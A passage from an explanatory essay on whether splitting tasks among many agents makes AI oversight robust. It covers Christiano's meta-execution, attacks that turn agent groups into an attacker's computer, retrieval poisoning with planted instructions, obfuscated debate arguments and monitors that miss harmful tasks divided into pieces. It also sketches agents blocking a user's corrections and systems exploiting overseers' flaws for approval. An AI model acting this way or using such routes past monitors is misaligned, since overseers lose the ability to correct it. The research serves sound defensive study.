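Christiano accepted this. He expected translations to get worse, and thought that after enough rounds an agent might not know any French and could only suggest using a dictionary. He proposed that the group learn how to use outside sources safely, including human translators. He also thought agents could recover a good deal by explicit reasoning. For image recognition, he tried a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One might say it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then describe the lines around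 an ear to support that. The dispute eventually narrows to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he thought the honest debater could win quite easily. However, the debaters had seen the picture, so the game didn't show that agents could find the right claims without seeing it.

Language is harder to break into parts. For example, one of Dai's test sentences describes a teacher's class in which "some of the undisciplined children" were unable to keep still for longer than a few seconds. Christiano proposed dividing the sentence in two at every possible place, then asking for the likely meanings of each half and which pairs of meanings make sense together. This readily gives the meaning that some of the undisciplined children were restless and others perhaps weren't. Dai also had in mind a looser meaning, that the undisciplined children in general were restless. Christiano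 thought the agents might find that meaning only by searching a very large collection of text or by considering nearby meanings that a speaker might have confused.

Dai's larger worry was that people use the same kind of inaccessible knowledge to understand a request and to help someone without taking control away from them. A low-bandwidth group might take instructions too literally and miss ambiguities. Learning from outside experts brings back the original problem, because an attack can corrupt experts who see long passages, while showing them only fragments doesn't give the group the knowledge it needs.

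Christiano replied that an agent can tolerably misunderstand what a user wants, as long as it treats its guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible. He also considered unreliable human experts a separate problem, since anyone who consults them faces it with or without AI. Dai answered that this still left a choice between breaking tasks up enough to be safe and keeping them whole enough to match the best systems.

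The choice may be easier for an overseer than for a translator, because an overseer can reject an answer it doesn't understand. But it would then also reject much good work, as the stack of seven safeguards did.

Loss of skill may also explain why Christiano later said that meta-execution can't work on its own. He said this in a short note added to the 2016 proposal, where he gave no reason but said he still found the basic approach plausible. His exchanges with Dai suggest the reason is that some knowledge comes only from trial and error. He gives the example of a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a sealed box. Someone who can observe only its inputs and outputs will at some point have to guess and check, and dividing the work among many careful reasoners doesn't change that.

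Dai raised a similar case. A network might learn to predict a property of a molecule directly from measurements, while agents who broke the problem down would have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, which is much harder for a model to learn. Christiano answered that the agents should look for whatever pattern the network relies on, even if nobody can explain why it works. Meta-execution would then need a safe way to find and use such patterns. He called searching for whatever performs well "scary business" because it brings back the ordinary problems of machine learning.

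### Running the attacker's program

In 2018, Christiano offered prizes for the best arguments that his approach would fail. He awarded $3,000 to a commenter who argued that small inputs might protect each agent without protecting the group. Meta-execution appears to be Turing complete, so agents following its rules could carry out any computation. One pointer could hold a program's data and another could track its current step. An attacker might therefore write an input that leads the agents to run a program of the attacker's choice. Each agent would read something harmless and answer it correctly, but together they would produce the output the attacker wanted.

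Suppose each agent sees only six pixels of an image, but together the agents multiply and add numbers until they have carried out all the calculations of an ordinary image classifier. An altered image that fools the classifier will then fool the group too, even though no agent has seen enough of the image to be fooled.

A group that can run any program doesn't have to run the attacker's. It could try to treat its input only as something to describe and check. The commenter doubted this would be enough, because many systems turn out to be Turing complete by accident. In return-oriented programming, a technique for attacking software, the attacker controls only the order in which fragments of the existing program run, but can often make them perform any computation without adding code. Limiting the number of operations doesn't solve the problem either, since a harmful program may be short.

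One fallback is to accept that such inputs exist and hope they are hard to find or seldom work. But Saunders pointed out that splitting might then make matters worse, because agents who see only fragments may not notice that the group is running something strange. This could cancel out the security that splitting gives each agent. Someone who read the whole input might notice at once that it looked like a program, but would also be exposed to any argument in it.

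### Well-behaved members in a badly behaved group

In his complexity argument, Christiano assumes that a group behaves well whenever all its members do. He regards this as an open question and offers a counterexample. In it, a group of agents is helping a user. They ask what the user wants and receive a description of the user's values, then ask which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem innocent, but the description will probably contain mistakes, and the best way to pursue mistaken values may include stopping the user from correcting them. The group then works against the user even though there is no attacker and no member means harm.

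A safer second question is what to do given that the description is only a best guess. Treating it as a guess gives the agents a reason to check with the user and leave the user in control. Christiano admitted he couldn't say exactly what the agents should do in general. He thought good sense wouldn't be enough and that the scheme's designers would need a better theory of which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

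He also worried about ideas that spread from agent to agent. In a large group, the ideas that spread furthest may be those that most reliably cause agents to repeat them, whether or not the ideas are useful. He thought applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups might control this, but he lacked the tools to analyse it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted the scheme more generally. He did not see how a large group of modestly capable agents could reach a powerful understanding together unless they were in effect running the code of a powerful AI that none of them understood. Christiano answered that bad behaviour comes from particular optimisation pressures. He would start with weak agents that are free of those pressures and combine them in ways that add no new ones. In his own counterexample, however, two ordinary questions are enough to add a new pressure.

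### Mistakes in the way a task is split

An attacker can also exploit how the group splits its check. In the earlier contract example, a false summary says that clause 14 cancels the penalty for late payment. Suppose the group splits its check into two questions. Does the contract have a clause 14? If clause 14 cancels the penalty, is the summary right that there is none? The agents correctly answer yes to both, so the group approves the summary without checking whether clause 14 cancels the penalty.

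Testing every foundational query would not reveal this flaw, because the agents would answer them all correctly. A system trained to earn the group's approval could also learn to exploit the flaw by citing irrelevant clauses.

Dai had already assumed low-bandwidth overseers when he raised this kind of problem with Christiano. Dai suggested training the system to imitate the group's answers instead of rewarding it for whatever the group approves, because searching for answers that score well also means searching for vulnerabilities in the group's judgment. Christiano thought developers might limit how far a system could drift from imitation. But he expected any competitive system to need some search for high-scoring actions, so someone would still have to fix the vulnerabilities. He mostly hoped that security amplification would fix them.

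This hope has some basis, because in meta-execution the agents themselves decide how to split a task. In a further round, they could split that decision too, and have other agents ask whether the two questions about clause 14 cover everything that matters. Those agents would catch the mistake only if one of them thought of the missing question.

Saunders suggested having several agents split the same task in different ways and treating disagreement as a warning. In the contract example, one split that included the missing question would be enough to trigger the warning. Dai replied that different random choices wouldn't help if every version relied on the same mistaken idea. For instance, if linguists in general were wrong about some concept, every way of splitting a sentence might repeat the error. Saunders agreed that randomness couldn't correct such a mistake, but thought the agents might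 recover if someone told them their final answer was wrong.

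## What evidence is there that splitting works?

Christiano, Dai and Saunders argued mostly from thought experiments. The clearest experimental support for splitting comes from research on image classifiers, which also produced the discouraging results on ensembles. This support applies when the attacker can change only part of the picture.

### Votes over strips of an image

In a patch attack, the attacker changes one small region of a picture as much as they like, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign, and leaves the rest alone. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, proposed a defence in which a classifier sees only a narrow vertical band of the picture, with the rest blanked out. The classifier votes once for each possible position of the band, and the class with the most votes wins.

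If the band is *s* columns wide and the patch is *m* columns wide, they overlap in at most *m* + *s* − 1 positions. At worst, the attacker moves each of those votes from the leading class to the runner-up, and each move shrinks the lead by two. The result therefore can't change if the lead is more than

2(*m* + *s* − 1)

CIFAR-10 images are 32 columns wide. One band starts at each column, wrapping around the edge if necessary, so there are 32 votes. If each band is 4 columns wide and the patch is 5 columns wide, the patch overlaps at most 8 bands, and any lead of more than 16 votes is safe. If 25 bands vote "cat" and 7 vote "dog", the attacker can narrow the result to 17 against 15, but "cat" still wins. At 24 against 8, the attacker could force a tie.

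This guarantee holds whatever the patch contains and however the network works inside. Levine and Feizi certified correct answers on 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a patch 5 pixels square, and their classifier got 83.8% of ordinary images right. For an earlier certified defence, those figures were 30.3% and 47.8% respectively. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% of images against a patch 42 pixels square, and their classifier got 44.6% of ordinary images right.

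The shape of the pieces matters as well as their size. In a picture 8 pixels square with a patch 3 pixels square, four pixels chosen at random include an attacked one 46% of the time. A block of four adjacent pixels overlaps the patch only 25% of the time, and is also easier for the classifier to recognise. Levine and Feizi could choose a good split because they knew the attacked pixels would be adjacent.

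The proof fails if the attacker can affect too many votes. A patch 14 columns wide touches 17 of the 32 bands, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote, and an attacker who may change every pixel, however slightly, touches them all. When Levine and Feizi tried a standard norm-bounded attack of this second kind, their classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network under the same attack, so dividing the image gave no protection against it.

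Vision transformers later made this kind of voting more practical. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), they raised its certified accuracy and reduced the computation it needs, without much loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But the guarantees still depend on limits on the attacker. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that they assume things about the size and position of the patch that may not hold for medical images, where faults can be irregular or scattered over several regions.

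### Reading passages separately

A similar defence exists for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of text or the web for relevant passages and a language model answers questions from them. The model normally reads all the passages together, so a single malicious one can corrupt the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a system in which the model answers from each passage separately and a further step combines the answers.

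Combining text answers is harder than counting votes for image labels, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answer based on each passage, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards those with low counts. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Because one malicious passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, the researchers can list every set of keywords an attacker could cause to remain and check the final answer each set produces.

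They tested this version of RobustRAG with Mistral-7B on 100 questions about current events, with ten passages each. With no attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for a system that read all the passages together. For 38% of the questions, they proved that no single malicious passage would make the answer wrong. Under two existing attacks, RobustRAG's accuracy was 72%, while the ordinary system's fell to 5% and 16%. Against the best possible attacker, RobustRAG's accuracy would probably be between 38% and 72%, since the proof allows for the worst case and stronger attacks than these two may exist.

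The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages, and disappears when five of the ten are malicious. Splitting also lowers the quality of longer answers. On short biographies with no attack, the keyword version scored 64.8 out of 100, against 78.4 for the ordinary system. Another version, which combines the model's predictions one token at a time, scored 71.2. On the news questions, the token version lost seven percentage points of accuracy, but recovered them when the model read passages in groups of three. But larger groups weaken the guarantee, because one malicious passage then corrupts a larger share of the votes. Saunders described a similar trade-off between overseers that read a lot at once and overseers that read very little.

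*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduced the loss on long answers. Its system also answers from each passage separately, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of passages that the search engine ranked higher. The language model then reads the chosen passages together. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages. In the attacked cases, one of the ten contained planted instructions. The news column gives the percentage of correct answers, and the biography column gives a score out of 100.

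| System | News questions: no attack / top passage attacked / bottom passage attacked | Biographies: no attack / top passage attacked / bottom passage attacked |
|---|---|---|
| All passages read together | 77 / 49 / 64 | 81 / 66 / 10 |
| RobustRAG | 71 / 68 / 70 | 61 / 60 / 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 / 76 | 80 / 78 / 79 |

Shen and colleagues proved that, with enough passages, the chosen set will almost certainly contain no malicious ones. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and that the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. The checker they used was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. The proof also assumes that malicious answers contradict honest ones. That is reasonable if an attacker wants the system to recommend a different product. But a passage that adds a false detail the others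 don't mention contradicts nothing, so it could be included in the chosen set.

Separate reading doesn't always work this well. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that answering from each passage alone and taking a majority vote cut one attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages, and to 31.4% with ten.

These systems also need several passages that the attacker doesn't control and that each contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues didn't test questions that require combining facts from different passages, as an overseer usually must when it judges an argument. A system in training writes its whole answer, like an attacker who can change every pixel. Separate reading could still protect an overseer that consults outside documents, if the system can tamper with only a few of them.

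### Errors that nobody can find

If the attacker writes every piece, the overseer can't rely on most of them being honest, so splitting only helps if it exposes the error. One way to do this is debate, in which two AI systems keep splitting the claim they disagree about until a human judge can settle one small part without checking the whole argument. Christiano tried this kind of game with pictures.

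*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of this scheme with human debaters. Many of the tests used physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. One tactic was to make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. To counter it, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had gone since. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

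Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is extremely hard to factor, though a quick test shows it is not prime. A dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. Splitting each range again only produces more claims, nearly all of them true. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, but in the physics debates, the obfuscated arguments looked much like honest ones.

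If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about an equally long argument that is sound. The judge would have to check most of the steps to tell the two arguments apart.

Iterated amplification has the same problem if a task splits into questions that the agents can't answer. Christiano's complexity argument doesn't address this, because it is about whether a small question can corrupt the agent that reads it, not whether the agent can answer it correctly.

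Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only two kinds of argument: those short enough that someone could find a single flaw, and those robust enough that only many flaws would make them wrong. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. Experts, like Dai's translator, often know things from long experience, and a proof that a layperson could check step by step might be impossibly long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems. A computation that is short for an AI may take too many steps for it to write out in a form people can judge.

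#### Rewarding doubt instead of discovery

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last one. The prover gains by being right about whether a probability is too high or too low, and gains more when the estimator's error is larger.

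Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims at the next level, the estimate there is off by about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's gains small on average without needing vastly more computing power.

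An honest prover needs a stable argument to win. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning a random quarter of the supporting studies leaves only half in favour, so the claim fails. Each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being judged wrongly, and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 50 subclaims to be true, ρ is 50.

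The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. But a single hidden flaw does the most damage in arguments where every step matters, so the protocol's resistance to such flaws comes partly from rejecting these arguments, including the correct ones.

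The protocol may also be hard to use in practice. With *d* levels of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), which is only 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and *d* is 5. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of *q* · 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, so splitting each claim into ten parts instead of two multiplies that factor by more than 80 million. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. The results are proofs about idealised debaters, so they don't show how well the protocol would train real models.

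### Harmful tasks made of harmless pieces

Sometimes the attacker does the splitting. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can achieve harmful results by dividing work among models that are each safe, and concluded that testing one model at a time is inadequate. Overseers that each judge one piece have a similar problem.

Split misuse is easier to detect when a monitor follows the whole sequence of requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that split misuse escaped detectors that read one prompt at a time, while defences that tracked a user's stream of requests showed promise. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much following the sequence helps. They had language models monitor simulated conversations in which an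 AI agent carries out a user's requests. In some conversations, the user had split a harmful goal into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests. In others, the harmful instructions came from a planted message, such as an email the agent read.

The table gives results for one monitoring model, Gemma 4, when it was allowed to wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. A flag counts as timely if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that achieves the harmful goal.

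| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks flagged | Divided tasks flagged in time | Planted instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the intent of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | No setting stayed within the 10% limit |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | Nearly 100% |
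| Quotes that another model selects from the conversation so far | 93% | 50% | Nearly 100% |

Monitors that saw the whole sequence caught most of the divided tasks they would have missed from a single message. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An overseer that flagged every suspicious beginning would also stop good work.

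The monitor in the last row did best on timing, and it is a simple case of decomposed oversight. One model reads the whole input and selects the quotes that matter, and another judges only those quotes. Unlike meta-execution, though, this setup lets one model see the whole input, and anything there that could mislead that model might affect which quotes it selects.

Pramod and colleagues caution that their results don't show how the monitors would fare against a deliberate attacker. They also cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were shown more of the history didn't catch the task, but a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs did. Such a record may suit a divided group, because members can share what they have noticed without the text that might mislead the others.

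### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020), a research organisation whose team included Saunders, tested whether a group of people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and supported each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the other steps, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

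Ought analysed 49 claims, of which 24 were true. Judges who saw only a claim did no better than chance. With two levels of support, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose the rule for combining ratings after seeing the results, and two other rules gave 59% and 55%. The choice of rule affected accuracy because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

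Under one plausible rule, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotes from the review, and no quote could show that something was absent.

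Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was describing immature adults. The evidence of their age was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and each quote was limited to about 200. The judge of that step therefore could not see a mistake that anyone who read the whole review could have seen.

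Ought suggested larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the expert's own words, any of which might have prevented these errors. The experiment also doesn't show whether splitting made the judges harder to mislead, because Ought didn't compare them with people who saw a complete two-level argument.

Some newer systems give the small judgements to language models. In *FormalJudge* (2026), models answer yes-or-no questions about what an AI agent did, using only the part of the record relevant to each question. A formal logic program then combines the answers. Ordinary code extracts numbers and labels where it can, so persuasive wording can't affect those steps. This design should prevent mistakes in combining the answers, but it would not add a question that had been left out, like the one about clause 14.

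Other questions are hard to split into simple facts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much evidence an experiment gives about whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about this however finely they divide the rest of the task. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but it is an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

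### What decides whether splitting helps

The results differ mainly because of how many pieces the attacker controls, whether the error is visible within a piece, and who does the splitting.

| Case | Pieces the attacker controls | Is the error visible within a piece? | Who splits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on an image | A few | Not necessarily | The defender | A guarantee if the vote is lopsided enough |
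| Small changes to every pixel | All | Not necessarily | The defender | No guarantee |
| Malicious passages among honest ones | A few | Not necessarily | The defender | Some guarantees and usually large gains |
| Obfuscated argument | All | Yes, but nobody knows which piece to check | The attacker | Failure, unless the rules penalise unstable arguments |
| Harmful task in harmless pieces | All | Often not | The attacker | Better detection if a monitor follows the sequence |
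| Ought's false claims | All the supporting steps | Sometimes not | The claim's author | Mixed |

If the attacker controls only a few pieces, the group can outvote those pieces without recognising the error. An overseer judging an answer from a system in training usually lacks this advantage, because the system wrote the whole answer. The overseer then has to find a piece in which the error shows. If the overseer chooses the split, as the agents do in meta-execution, the system at least can't choose divisions that hide the error. But if the error lies in how the pieces fit together, some member of the group has to ask about that connection, and the group has to be able to answer.
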